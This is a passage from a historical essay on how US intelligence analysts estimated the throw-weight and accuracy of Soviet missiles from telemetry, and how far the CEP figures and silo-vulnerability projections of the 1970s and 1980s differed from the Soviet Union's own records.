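Leftover propellant causes another error, because it looks the same as payload on the curve. When American and Soviet negotiators later wrote rules for calculating throw-weight under START, they assumed that a liquid-fuelled stage might shut down with up to 2 per cent of its propellant unburned, and a solid-fuelled one with up to 1 per cent. The US commentary *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-Weight Protocol*, available online from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), explains that these limits were meant to stop either side from understating what a missile could lift. In the example, 2 per cent of the propellant is 2 tonnes,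 which would make the payload look about 7 per cent too heavy.

Analysts can estimate the difference in payload between two flights of the same missile more reliably than the payload of a single flight. If they have the wrong weight for the empty stage, the error is the same in both estimates and cancels when they subtract one from the other. Errors in reading each flight's telemetry curve do not cancel.

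### Working out the size

The example assumed 100 tonnes of propellant, but a real analyst had to work out that figure. Acceleration alone was not enough, because a small missile and a large one can have identical acceleration curves. In the 1969 article *The SS-8 Controversy*, Brandwein compared the analyst to an engineer who can see only a car's dashboard. The engineer could tell from the dials that the car had a petrol engine, but could hardly tell whether the engine was the size of a Volkswagen's or a Cadillac's.

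Analysts therefore looked for anything in the telemetry that depended on physical size. One clue was sloshing. Traces of the liquid level in a tank occasionally showed a slow ripple as the propellant washed from side to side. If the liquid is deeper than the tank is wide, the rate of sloshing depends only on the tank's diameter and the missile's acceleration. For a round tank the standard formula is

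$$D \approx 0.093\,\frac{a}{f^2}$$

where $D$ is the diameter in metres, $a$ the accelerometer reading in metres per second squared, and $f$ the number of ripples per second. At 20 metres per second squared, a tank whose contents slosh 0.8 times a second is about 2.9 metres across.

Analysts estimated the length of a missile's lower propellant tank from vibrations in its feed pipe. Most missiles have one propellant tank above the other, and a long pipe carries propellant from the upper tank past the lower one to the engine, so the pipe is roughly as long as the lower tank. In American missiles this pipe vibrated somewhat like an organ pipe, with longer pipes vibrating at lower frequencies, and the vibration appeared in the pressure readings at the pump inlet. Analysts estimated the length of the Soviet pipe by comparing its frequency with those of missiles they knew.

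The level sensors also revealed the shape of the tanks. The liquid level falls steadily in the straight part of the tank, then faster as the bottom narrows. The pattern of the final drop shows whether the bottom is a cone or a dome and, combined with the time each part took to empty, gives the ratio of the tank's length to its diameter.

Analysts inferred the propellant from level sensors in the missile's two tanks. If the tanks are equally wide and one level falls twice as fast as the other, the engine burns two volumes of one liquid for every volume of the other. Liquid oxygen burns efficiently with the common fuels at ratios below about 1.6 to 1, while nitric acid works well at 2 to 1, so a ratio of 2 to 1 suggests nitric acid. The choice also affects the missile's weight, because nitric acid is about a third denser than liquid oxygen.

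Analysts could roughly estimate an engine's thrust from how it shut down. They had found that the larger an American engine was, the longer its chamber pressure took to fall to zero, and the Soviet engines whose thrust they already knew fit the same curve. Brandwein thought this method could distinguish an engine for the giant Saturn rocket from one for the much smaller Titan, but not much more. He had less hope of estimating a missile's size from the way the whole missile shook. The frequency of the shaking changed as the propellant burned and jumped when the nose cone came off, but a missile is too complicated to treat as a hollow tube, and analysts had learned very little this way.

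### Calibrating the instruments

By 1964 analysts had found the scale of two Soviet instruments, a level sensor and the accelerometer.

The level sensor produced a trace with a series of humps as the liquid fell past it. Analysts knew the length of one missile's tank from an independent method. To find how far the level fell over eight humps, they divided the time the eight humps took by the total burning time and multiplied by the tank's length. They could then measure the tanks of any other Soviet missile that carried the same sensor.

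The accelerometer was harder. The usual method was to reconstruct the entire powered flight, normally by computer. The inputs included the probable launch site, the times when the stages started and stopped, the missile's position and speed at burnout, its programmed turn, and estimates of air resistance. The analyst then looked for the scale that made the accelerations add up to the right speed. For a single stage above the atmosphere, the steady-thrust equation shows how this works. The speed the engine adds is

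$$\Delta v = g K_2 \ln \frac{W_{\text{ignition}}}{W_{\text{burnout}}}$$

where $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. The weight ratio in Brandwein's example is 3.5, whose natural logarithm is 1.25. If the rest of the evidence showed that the second stage added 3,700 metres per second, after allowing for gravity, then $K_2$ would be about 300 seconds.

Telemetry from before lift-off made all this unnecessary. An accelerometer on a missile standing on its launch pad reads exactly one g, so the analyst can compare later readings with that one. But ground posts received signals from the pad only when unusual weather bent them along the Earth's surface. The Rhyolite satellite probably made this easier method available much more often in the 1970s.

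Analysts could now work out the weight of the propellant from its density and the size of the tanks, then divide by the burning time to get the flow rate. In the example, 100 tonnes in 145 seconds is 0.69 tonnes a second. Multiplying the flow rate by 203 seconds gives a weight of 140 tonnes at ignition, and multiplying it by the specific impulse of 300 seconds gives a thrust of about 207 tonnes. This explains why the official whom Robinson quoted worried in 1979 about losing fuel-flow data to encryption, and said that range, throw-weight and launch weight would then be hard to determine. Without that channel, an analyst would have to calculate the flow rate from the tanks.

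Every estimate depended on earlier ones. If an analyst reads the sloshing 2.5 per cent too slow, the formula makes the tank seem about 5 per cent too wide and its volume about 11 per cent too large. The propellant in the example becomes nearly 111 tonnes, the weight at burnout 44 tonnes, and the payload 34 tonnes instead of 30, or 14 per cent too heavy. Brandwein ended his article by warning that a mistaken conclusion would spread errors just as a correct one led to further discoveries.

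### The SS-6 goes on show

Analysts could rarely check their work against a real missile. They got a chance in 1967, when the Soviet Union exhibited the SS-6, its first ICBM, at the Paris Air Show. By then the analysts had studied the missile's signals for about ten years. In *The Case of the SS-6*, published in the CIA's journal in 1969, Wonus called the earlier assessment "disappointingly wide of the mark" and blamed poor judgment, saying the data had been good enough.

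Most of the mistakes came from assuming that Soviet engineers built rockets the American way. The clearest example is how analysts misidentified the propellant. Level sensors showed that the liquid in the central stage's two tanks fell at about the same rate. Analysts assumed the tanks were equally wide, as an American designer would probably have made them, and concluded that the engine burned equal volumes of the two liquids. From this and the specific impulse, they decided that the fuel was an amine, a nitrogen-based compound, burned with liquid oxygen.

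In his 1964 article, Brandwein stated that he was assuming the two tanks had equal diameters, and called the assumption reasonable. In Paris, the lower tank was visibly much narrower than the upper one. The true ratio was about 1.6 to 1, which is consistent with an upper tank about a quarter wider on average. The fuel was kerosene, as Soviet announcements at the time suggested and some American analysts had believed.

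Analysts also misjudged the engines. The telemetry showed that the central stage and the four boosters around it used essentially the same engine. But an American designer would have used different engines, so analysts scaled down the specific impulse of the central stage according to American practice and assigned that figure to the first stage. The figure was wrong, which made their estimates of the missile's thrust and weight wrong too. Analysts also guessed the weight of the structure from American rockets, and failed to realise that each engine had several combustion chambers. Soviet engineers normally fitted instruments to monitor the shutdown of the separate chambers, but only on early test flights, and the Americans had no telemetry from the powered part of those flights.

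Analysts argued at length even over how the SS-6's stages were arranged. The American Atlas had a single set of tanks and dropped some of its engines on the way up, while the SS-6 dropped four complete boosters. In an early *National Intelligence Estimate* that the State Department has since published, the agencies considered both arrangements and thought the Atlas type somewhat more likely.

The analysts guessed the fuel wrong but still got the payload right, because they based it on a measurement that did not depend on the fuel. The accelerometer on the central stage was one of the few they had calibrated from a signal on the launch pad, so they could be sure of that stage's specific impulse and main performance figures. They also correctly worked out that the missile had five engines, and where its tanks and pipes were. In Wonus's view, they should have calculated the first stage's specific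 impulse from its own acceleration data, which they had plenty of, instead of borrowing American figures.

### Two estimates of the SS-8

The SS-8 caused a worse dispute because analysts had little evidence of its size. It first flew from Tyuratam on 9 April 1961, only about two months after the SS-7, another new ICBM. Some analysts thought the Soviet Union must want the SS-8 for something the smaller SS-7 could not do. They believed it was a giant missile meant to carry the enormous bombs that Soviet leaders were boasting about at the time.

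Scientists working for the Air Force seemed to confirm this. They combined a short film of one re-entry with the telemetry, calculated how much the air had slowed the re-entry vehicle, and put its weight at about 25,000 pounds (11 tonnes). But their calculation assumed the vehicle was a cone with a rounded tip, and other contractors pointed out that a more complicated shape would make the result worthless.

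Other evidence suggested a small missile. The telemetry of the SS-8's second stage closely resembled that of an upper stage the Soviets had used to send off a space probe. Analysts were confident that this stage had a thrust of about 65,000 pounds, far too little for an 11-tonne payload. The SS-8 also flew very often, with its fifth launch only three days after the fourth.

The sharpest exchange was about engine shutdown. Contractors had plotted shutdown time against thrust for many engines, from 0.09 seconds for the 16,000-pound engine of the Agena upper stage to 0.54 seconds for the 1,500,000-pound engine of the Apollo booster. The SS-8's second stage always shut down in 0.16 to 0.18 seconds, which on this curve corresponded to a thrust between 45,000 and 100,000 pounds, a small engine even at the top of the range. Those who believed the SS-8 was a big missile replied that no law of physics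 connected the two quantities, since shutdown time depends on the valves. They produced test records of an Atlas engine that had stopped in a fraction of its usual time after engineers fitted a new valve.

In early 1963 the U.S. intelligence agencies could not agree on the size of the SS-8, so they published two estimates. The missile weighed either about 160,000 pounds with a 3,500-pound warhead, or about 660,000 pounds with a 17,500-pound one. That summer a panel of six scientists under Marvin Stern, an aerospace executive, heard the evidence for a week and decided that the payload was probably 4,000 to 5,000 pounds. In October the agencies adopted the smaller figure, though the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency still held that the nose cone might weigh 10,000 pounds or a little more. The Soviet Union settled the question by displaying the missile in the Moscow parade of November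 1964, which showed that its re-entry vehicle had to weigh between 3,000 and 4,000 pounds.

Brandwein concluded that analysts should trust the data over their ideas about what the Soviet Union needed. But by his own account, the Stern panel found the evidence for the SS-7's size hardly better than the evidence for the SS-8's. Nobody had argued about the SS-7 because everyone had expected a small missile, so agreement among the agencies could simply reflect a shared expectation.

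Comparisons with American rockets misled analysts about the SS-6, but the shutdown curve, built mostly from American engines, gave the right answer for the SS-8. The curve drew on many engines, including some Soviet ones, and several unrelated clues agreed with it. The SS-6 analysts had assumed that Soviet designers followed particular American habits, such as equal tanks, and for the engines had trusted those assumptions over the Soviet telemetry.

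### Solid fuel and several warheads

In 1964 Brandwein could write that all the major Soviet ballistic missiles burned liquid fuel. Many of his clues depend on this, because a solid-fuelled missile has no pumps, turbine or feed pipe, and no liquid to slosh. CSIS's *RT-2PM Topol (SS-25)* describes a later missile with three solid-fuel stages and a post-boost vehicle. It lists a launch weight of 45.1 tonnes and a payload of one tonne, 5 per cent of which is only 50 kilograms.

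The thrust of a solid-fuel motor also varies with the area of propellant burning, so its acceleration need not follow a hyperbola. Analysts can still find the weight ratio from the speed equation, because the area under the acceleration trace is the speed the motor added, however the thrust varies. Unlike the hyperbola method, this requires a calibrated accelerometer and a good value for the specific impulse. In Brandwein's example, a 2 per cent error in the specific impulse would change the calculated payload by nearly 5 per cent.

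Acceleration therefore became even more important, and in the *Protocol on Telemetric Information* START's negotiators agreed to exchange acceleration records for every stage and for the post-boost vehicle, accurate to a tenth of a metre per second squared. The US commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, says these records help to work out throw-weight and to count the releases of re-entry vehicles, including simulated ones.

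Analysts can learn more from the end of the flight when a missile carries several warheads. Each time the post-boost vehicle drops a re-entry vehicle it becomes lighter, so the same thrusters accelerate it more. If it weighs 4 tonnes with its load, is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, and releases a re-entry vehicle of 400 kilograms, its acceleration at the next firing will be about 2.2 metres per second squared. From the size of that increase, analysts can work out what share of the weight was released. If the vehicle only simulated a release, making the same manoeuvre but dropping nothing, there would be no such increase.

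An analyst also had to decide where the payload began. START counts the last main stage towards throw-weight, along with any propellant still on board, only if that stage, rather than a separate post-boost vehicle, releases the re-entry vehicles. In the worked example, counting it would raise the throw-weight from 30 tonnes to at least 40, even though the telemetry readings would be the same. American negotiators had written the rule for the Soviet SS-N-23, a submarine-launched missile, but late in the talks the Soviet side announced that it had no missiles that worked this way. The United States did not contest this for the SS-N-23 but reserved the right to contest the figures for any similar missile in future.

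Tests also did not always show what a missile could carry in war. On early test flights, Soviet engineers loaded missiles with extra telemetry equipment, which counted as payload, and flew them short of full range. START's rules therefore allow some early tests of a new missile to be left out of the payload calculation. They also require each side to calculate the greatest weight that a new ICBM could deliver to 11,000 kilometres, nearly twice the distance from Tyuratam to Kamchatka.

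## How missile accuracy was estimated, and how far the estimates were off

Analysts could calculate a missile's weight from its acceleration using the laws of motion. Accuracy was harder to estimate because it is measured by how far warheads land from their aim points. Americans could use ships, aircraft and radars to observe warheads coming down over Kamchatka, but only the Soviet testers knew the aim points.

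### Estimating a miss without knowing the target

Repeated tests helped somewhat, because analysts could calculate a CEP from the spread of warheads fired at the same point. The spread did not reveal a constant error, such as a mapping mistake that sent every warhead a kilometre too far. Analysts also had to assume that all the warheads had the same aim point, which was risky with a MIRVed missile.

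Ten landings are also a small sample. If they give an estimated CEP of 400 metres and the misses follow a bell curve, the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about 320 to 550 metres. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value nine times in ten.

The other approach was to judge how good the guidance system was and calculate the misses it would cause. In inertial guidance, accelerometers measure the pushes on the missile, gyroscopes keep track of its direction, and a computer adds up the readings and stops the engines at the right speed. The warhead then coasts, so a tiny error in speed becomes a large miss. Take a missile on the path that needs the least speed to reach a target at range $L$, and ignore the Earth's rotation and the height at which the engines stop. Each extra metre per second carries the warhead too far by this many metres:

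$$\frac{4R\,s(1+s)}{v\sqrt{1-s^2}}, \qquad s=\sin\frac{L}{2R}$$

Here $R$ is the radius of the Earth and $v$ is the speed when the engines stop. Over the 6,300 kilometres from Tyuratam to Kamchatka, $v$ is about 6.3 kilometres a second, and each metre per second of error moves the landing point by about 3,200 metres. A warhead that lands 400 metres too far was travelling about 13 centimetres a second too fast, an error of one part in 50,000. Analysts struggled to measure a ratio on an intercepted trace to 3 per cent, so they could not detect an error that small from the trace.

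Analysts could instead look for signs of quality, such as how finely the post-boost vehicle adjusted its speed before it released each warhead. If its thrusters could change the speed only in steps of half a metre per second, a warhead could land up to 800 metres long or short, however good the accelerometers were. Another sign was re-entry speed, because a slender, fast re-entry vehicle spends less time in the lower atmosphere, where the wind can push it off course. To judge the accelerometers and gyroscopes, analysts had to make assumptions about what Soviet factories could build.

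Those assumptions had a large effect on the estimates. Suppose that guidance errors alone would give a CEP of 300 metres, errors in releasing the warhead 150, and wind and air resistance 200. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is about 390 metres. An analyst who believes that the Soviet instruments are twice as accurate as they are will put the guidance error at 150 metres and the total at about 290. These numbers are invented, but the real American and Soviet figures for the missiles of the late 1970s differed by about as much.

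The agencies knew early on how little evidence they had. The CIA (1957), in a special estimate drafted with the other agencies, put the CEP of the first Soviet ICBM at 5 nautical miles (9 kilometres) or less. A few years later, in an estimate since published by the State Department, the agencies put the figure at about 2 nautical miles, or about 3 under operational conditions, and thought 1 nautical mile possible between 1965 and 1970. They called the uncertainty about future CEPs "very great", and judged the reliability of Soviet missiles from the general state of technology, American experience and "what little intelligence is available". By late 1963, in another estimate published by the State Department, they expected most of the Soviet force to reach about 1 nautical mile by mid-1965.

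### The argument over method in 1975

The 1974 estimates were much lower. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the agencies agreed that the first Soviet MIRVed missiles, which entered service that year, had a CEP no better than about 0.25 nautical miles (470 metres). They thought the next generation, due in the early 1980s, could reach 0.15 nautical miles (280 metres).

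Some influential outsiders, including members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, thought these figures understated the Soviet threat. The board was a panel of private citizens and former officials that reviewed intelligence work for the White House. On 4 December 1975 it met the officials responsible for that year's estimate on Soviet strategic forces. An official on the estimators' side wrote the minutes, now public as the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, so they may favour that side. Howard Stoertz, the National Intelligence Officer for strategic programmes, had reached ICBM accuracy in a prepared briefing when two board members, the physicists Edward Teller and John Foster, interrupted him, and he never finished it.

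Teller asked whether the analysts had consulted the Draper Laboratory, which designed American guidance systems. Foster said they had, but he thought the accuracy figures came mainly from people who interpreted intelligence rather than people who built guidance systems. Foster also asked why the Soviet Union would need until 1982 to match the Minuteman II, an American missile of the 1960s. Stoertz replied that analysts had to use the evidence from Soviet tests. He added that Soviet warheads were so powerful that they could threaten American silos without matching American accuracy.

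In his question, Foster assumed that Soviet engineers wanted the same accuracy as American engineers and should have reached it at about the same pace. Similar assumptions about Soviet design had misled the analysts who studied the SS-6.

The sharpest exchange was over the SS-9 (Soviet name R-36), the heavy missile that the SS-18 replaced. Albert Latter, a physicist who had worked at RAND, had estimated its accuracy by a different method, and Foster complained that the official estimates did not mention Latter's result even as an alternative. The figures are missing from the released minutes, but Teller told the board that the difference in accuracy had the same effect on hard targets as an eightfold increase in warhead yield. Halving the CEP has much the same effect, so Latter's figure must have been about half the official one.

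Foster said nobody had disputed Latter's method. Stoertz answered that Foster must mean "refuted", because the agencies' best analysts had examined the method and rejected it on three grounds. But he conceded that the chance of ever refuting it with information from remote sensors was close to zero. Two groups of experts could therefore reach estimates that differed by a factor of two, and no observation from outside the Soviet Union could settle the question. Teller concluded that the agencies should stop writing about accuracy as if it were a scientific result and should not set aside a careful expert's figure. Stoertz said the agencies could not blend the two methods, because each stood alone and led to a different answer.

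Stoertz then defended the estimate against the charge that it was too cautious. The analysts had used 90 per cent confidence intervals. They had assumed that Soviet engineers would fix the problems with their MIRV mechanisms, and that missiles in service would come close to their full potential within a few years. They had also assumed that an attack with two warheads on each silo was at least as likely to succeed as to fail. Stoertz thought these choices probably credited the Soviet Union with more than it would achieve.

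The two sides also disagreed about what an estimate was for. Foster wanted to see the worst and best cases the data would support. George Carver, who supervised the National Intelligence Officers, said the agencies could not just give a president two extremes and had to judge what was most likely. Leo Cherne, a board member who had defended the estimate against Teller on other points, sided with the critics here because he thought the country could not risk an "optimistic" error. Robert Galvin, another member, liked the estimate as it stood and thought dissents such as the Air Force's should prompt the president to ask more questions.

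### Team B and the revised figures

The board got its outside review the following year. Its members had complained since at least 1974 that the estimates understated the Soviet threat, according to Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE*, a history of how the agencies produced their estimates. CIA director William Colby persuaded President Ford not to allow an outside review while the 1975 estimate was under way. The State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* records that Colby also told Ford the new estimate was more explicit than earlier ones about its uncertainties. In 1976 Ford faced a challenge from the right of the Republican Party, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed to the review.

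Team B was three panels of outsiders, though people usually speak of it as one, and each panel worked from the same secret data as the agencies. Two dealt with technical questions, including missile accuracy, and the third with Soviet objectives. The third panel's report, finished in December 1976, made Team B famous. According to Pulcini, it included the claim that the Soviet Union was already ahead in the number and accuracy of its ICBMs.

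In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the membership of the objectives panel had predetermined its conclusions, but called the exchanges on technical questions "the most rewarding", with real give-and-take. It also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. The committee looked only at procedure and did not judge whose estimates were right. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker.

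After 1976 the agencies generally used a CEP of about 400 metres for the first MIRVed missiles instead of 470. Podvig takes the lower figure from the historian John Prados and thinks the change made little difference by itself. The change is also smaller than the uncertainty in a ten-warhead sample, which could easily give a CEP of 400 metres when the true value is 470.

In October 1977 Soviet crews began testing improved versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, and American analysts estimated their CEP at 0.12 to 0.15 nautical miles, or 220 to 280 metres. The agencies had not expected such accuracy until the early 1980s. Fears that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of the Minuteman force rested on these estimates. In April 1981 the CIA wrote that the accuracy of the newest Soviet weapons "now exceeds that of US systems".

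### The figures in Vitalii Kataev's papers

Vitalii Kataev was a senior adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. He kept copies of official documents and notes on missile programmes, which are now at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. Podvig used them to compile the Soviet Union's own accuracy figures.

| Soviet missiles | American estimate of CEP | CEP from Soviet documents |
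|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, in service from 1974 and 1975 | 470 m, then about 400 m | 650 to 700 m |
| Improved versions, first tested in October 1977 | 220 to 280 m | 350 to 430 m |
| The last SS-18 model and the silo-based SS-24, in service in numbers from 1988 | | 220 m |

The first missiles had CEPs about 40 to 50 per cent larger than the agencies' original figure. Team B's outside review widened the gap to between 60 and 75 per cent. For the improved versions, the Soviet figures were between 25 and 95 per cent larger than the American estimates, depending on which ends of the two ranges one compares. The Soviet Union did eventually build missiles with a CEP of 220 metres, but it did not decide to develop them until 1983.

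Soviet engineers measured accuracy by "maximum error", which is 2.7 times the standard deviation of the misses, so Podvig had to convert their figures to CEP. If the misses follow a bell curve, the CEP is 1.18 standard deviations, which makes the maximum error about 2.3 times the CEP. Podvig therefore divided each maximum error by 2.3 and rounded the result. On the same assumption, about 97 per cent of warheads land within the maximum error and the rest land farther away. An analyst who mistook the maximum error for a CEP would think the missile more than twice as inaccurate as it was.

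Multiplying the converted figures by 2.3 gives round numbers. The 350 to 430 metres becomes 0.8 to 1 kilometre, 700 metres becomes 1.6 kilometres, and 220 metres becomes half a kilometre. The Soviet documents probably contained rounded planning values, so differences of 20 or 30 metres in the table mean little. Podvig could also check accuracy directly, because one of Kataev's documents plots where individual warheads landed in tests of the improved SS-17. Their CEP is about 400 metres, and the SS-18 and SS-19 did about as well.

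Those missiles flew about 6,300 kilometres in the tests, but Soviet and American missile bases are 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres apart. Podvig says the test results need correcting for this difference, but the details required are unavailable. As a rough guide, the formula for speed errors shows that an error causing a 400-metre miss at Kamchatka would cause a miss of 540 metres at 8,000 kilometres and 640 at 9,000. The true increase would be smaller, because sideways errors grow more slowly with distance and some of the miss arises during re-entry. If the American figures were meant for wartime ranges, the agencies overestimated Soviet accuracy by more than the table suggests.

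The agencies eventually corrected part of the mistake. Podvig, citing Prados, reports that in 1985 they raised the estimated CEP of the SS-19 from 0.12 to 0.21 nautical miles, or from about 220 metres to 390. The new estimate was in the middle of the range of Soviet figures for the improved version, which analysts had by then been watching for almost eight years.

### Earlier misses in both directions

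American analysts had made large mistakes about Soviet missiles before, sometimes by underestimating them. *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991* (Haines and Leggett, 2001) reprints parts of two reviews, from February 1976 and April 1989, in which the CIA examined its own record.

The best-known mistake was the "missile gap". Around 1960 the agencies took seriously Nikita Khrushchev's boast that Soviet factories would turn out ICBMs "like sausages", and predicted far more missiles than the Soviet Union deployed. Satellite photographs showed that it had few, and in 1961, according to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, President Kennedy received estimates that the gap was a myth.

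The agencies then made the opposite mistake and predicted too few missiles. In a mid-1960s estimate published by the State Department, they counted 224 operational Soviet ICBM launchers and predicted between 500 and 1,000 for 1975. Kataev's figures show 1,254 by 1970, without counting the older types. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* suggests that one reason was the Board of National Estimates' belief that the Soviet Union could not realistically hope for decisive superiority. The 1976 reviewers thought that the estimators had underrated both the Soviet leaders' determination and the political and institutional pressure to keep building.

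The 1989 reviewers found that analysts had used the rapid Soviet build-up of the late 1960s as a guide to future deployment, although the Soviet Union never built at that rate again. In every estimate from 1974 to 1986, the agencies expected it to replace its weapons much faster than it did. In 1975 they predicted that it would replace more than 90 per cent of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 per cent. Of the 17 weapon systems whose arrival they predicted from 1970 on, ten came later than predicted, six on time and one earlier. The reviewers gave three reasons: analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted, Moscow had slowed some programmes to comply with arms control limits, and some had run into expensive technical trouble.

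In the mid-1970s the agencies predicted the total number of Soviet strategic warheads fairly well by luck, because two errors offset each other. They assumed about half the true number of warheads on each submarine-launched missile, and they expected new missiles to arrive faster than they did. Forecasts for ICBMs alone were less accurate. Podvig reports a 1974 projection of 7,000 to 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, while Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500. In 1981 and 1982 the agencies still predicted about 10,000 by 1988, assuming that Moscow would not keep to SALT II.

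### Why analysts credited Soviet missiles with too much accuracy

Podvig attributes the error over the improved missiles mainly to misidentification. The agencies expected a new, more accurate generation in the early 1980s. When improved versions of existing missiles flew in October 1977, analysts apparently took them for that generation and gave them the accuracy they had predicted for it. In fact, Soviet engineers had put a better guidance system and post-boost vehicle on rockets they had otherwise changed little. The dates support this explanation. Robert Soule's paper for the Congressional Budget Office, which Podvig cites as a source for the new American figures, came out in January 1978, only three months after the first flights. Nobody could have measured a CEP reliably from so few tests, so the analysts must have relied heavily on their expectations.

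Neither this nor Team B can explain the error for the first generation, because the agencies had already made it in 1974, before Team B met. The panel's revision accounted for about 70 metres of an error that was by then 250 to 300 metres, or roughly a quarter. Worst-case reasoning of the kind Foster and Cherne wanted therefore made the error worse, but most of it came from the agencies' own analysts, who believed they were estimating the most likely value. Stoertz had listed several assumptions that leaned the same way. If analysts lean even slightly toward the more threatening assumption at each step, they end up some distance from the most likely answer.

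Institutional interest is harder to weigh, though there is good evidence that officials wanted particular answers about Soviet missiles. Pulcini describes how, in 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that the SS-9 had MIRVs or soon would, while the Nixon administration was seeking votes for a missile defence system. The CIA's analysts disagreed. Under pressure, CIA director Richard Helms had them add compromise wording to that year's estimate, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department, the NSA and the Air Force dissented in its footnotes. In 1976 the CIA's reviewers still listed the multiple-warhead SS-9 among the weapons whose capabilities had caused persistent disagreement.

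Political interest probably explains which accuracy figures officials repeated in public better than it explains how analysts arrived at them. The 1974 figure was a consensus that included the CIA analysts who had resisted the Pentagon over the SS-9, and the 1985 revision went against the interests of an administration that was asking Congress for new missiles.

Foster, one of the outside critics, told the 1975 meeting that "history shows" intelligence had always underestimated Soviet capabilities. He was right about the number of missiles in the 1960s. But two months later the CIA's reviewers wrote that, if the current estimates were correct, earlier ones had predicted accurate MIRVed missiles too soon, although they had underestimated throw-weight and the number of warheads. The current estimates credited Soviet missiles with too much accuracy, so the earlier predictions were further off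 than the reviewers reported. That summer the board's outside panels began work to find out whether the agencies had been underestimating the Soviet Union.

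## How accuracy figures produced the window of vulnerability

American analysts used the estimates of Soviet accuracy to calculate how many of their own missiles would survive a Soviet attack. In the late 1970s their calculations suggested that the Soviet Union could soon destroy nearly all of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos with a fraction of its own force. People who feared this spoke of a "window of vulnerability" that would last until new American missiles entered service in the mid to late 1980s.

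### Calculating how many silos survive

The distance within which a warhead destroys a silo is called the lethal radius. By the bell-curve formula for CEP, the chance of landing that close is

$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(LR/\mathrm{CEP})^2}$$

where $LR$ is the lethal radius. The missile may also fail, so $P$ has to be multiplied by the reliability $\rho$, the chance that everything works. If the attacker aims two warheads from different missiles at each silo, the silo survives only if both fail, and the chance of destroying it is

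$$1 - (1 - \rho P)^2$$

A half-megaton warhead, like those on the improved SS-18, has a lethal radius of about 340 metres against a silo that can survive 1,500 psi. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) gives roughly 300 metres for the same warhead against a 2,000 psi silo, which becomes 330 metres at 1,500 psi when scaled by the cube root of the hardness. The difference is too small to matter. According to *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, a 2001 study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, the blast pressure at a given distance is uncertain by about 20 per cent either way, which makes the lethal radius uncertain by 6 or 7 per cent.

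With a CEP of 250 metres, in the middle of the American estimates for the improved missiles, $P$ is 0.72. At 85 per cent reliability each warhead has a 61 per cent chance of destroying the silo. The chance that both warheads fail is 0.39 × 0.39, or 0.15, so about 150 silos in 1,000 survive. With a CEP of 370 metres, the figure for the improved SS-18 in Kataev's papers, $P$ falls to 0.44 and about 390 silos survive.

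| CEP | Where the figure comes from | Silos destroyed by two warheads each | Survivors out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | Lowest American estimate | 90% | 100 |
| 250 m | Middle of the American range | 85% | 150 |
| 280 m | Highest American estimate | 79% | 210 |
| 370 m | Soviet figure, improved SS-18 | 61% | 390 |
| 430 m | Highest Soviet figure, improved missiles | 51% | 490 |

Reliability limits what accuracy can achieve. If 15 per cent of warheads fail, aiming two perfectly accurate warheads at each of 1,000 silos would still leave about 22 silos standing.

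### The projections and the Soviet figures

In 1978 the agencies projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of the 1,000 Minuteman silos would survive an attack with two warheads per silo. For the simple model to give 17 survivors, Soviet weapons would have to work at least 87 per cent of the time and almost never miss. The agencies used a more complicated procedure, and may have assumed that Soviet crews could replace missiles that failed early in flight. In 1981 they wrote that in a "well-executed strike" Soviet ICBMs could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the silos, and could destroy about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. These percentages are close to the table's results for CEPs of 280 and 220 metres.

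Podvig repeated the calculation for each year with the accuracies, yields and missile numbers in the Soviet documents, assuming 1,500 psi silos, 85 per cent reliability and no interference between warheads. In this calculation, the Soviet force barely reached the American figure for 1981 in 1991. The model reproduced the agencies' results when Podvig used their accuracies and yields, so the ten-year gap comes from the different inputs.

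Accuracy limited the Soviet force more than the number of warheads did. By Podvig's figures, the improved SS-18s and SS-19s carried about 2,400 warheads by 1981, enough to aim two at every Minuteman silo. For the first generation of these missiles, with 0.4-megaton warheads, the same formula gives about 40 per cent of silos destroyed at the agencies' original CEP of 470 metres, about 50 per cent at the 400 metres they used after Team B, and less than 25 per cent at the Soviet figures of 650 to 700 metres.

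Podvig concludes that the Soviet force "never had the capability to destroy most" of the Minuteman force. That is too strong for Podvig's own model, in which the improved missiles destroy more than half of the silos. The conclusion holds only after allowing for factors the model omits, or under assumptions less favourable to the Soviet missiles. With the 75 per cent reliability and 2,000 psi silos that Bunn and Tsipis assumed, missiles with a CEP of 370 metres would destroy 47 per cent of the silos.

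Some published American work from the time came close to the Soviet figures. Podvig cites Soule's 1978 Congressional Budget Office paper for the lower American CEPs, but it assumed 1,200 to 1,500 feet (370 to 460 metres) for the missiles then entering service. At 1,200 feet, Soule calculated that an attack would destroy about 55 per cent of American ICBMs, with a 5 per cent chance that 60 per cent would survive. The closeness to the Soviet figures was partly luck, because Soule assumed the SS-18 carried 1.5-megaton warheads, three times the yield of those on the improved version. Soule expected more than 90 per cent destruction only from a future missile accurate to 600 feet (about 180 metres).

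### Soviet silos that were softer than they seemed

The agencies also estimated how many Soviet missiles would survive an American attack, which required knowing how hard the Soviet silos were. Kataev's papers record the hardness of the silos.

| Silo hardness | Share of Soviet silos, 1979 | Share, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 psi | 24% | 31% |
| 900 psi | 20% | 20% |
| 450 psi | 14% | 8% |
| 150 psi or less | 41% | 41% |

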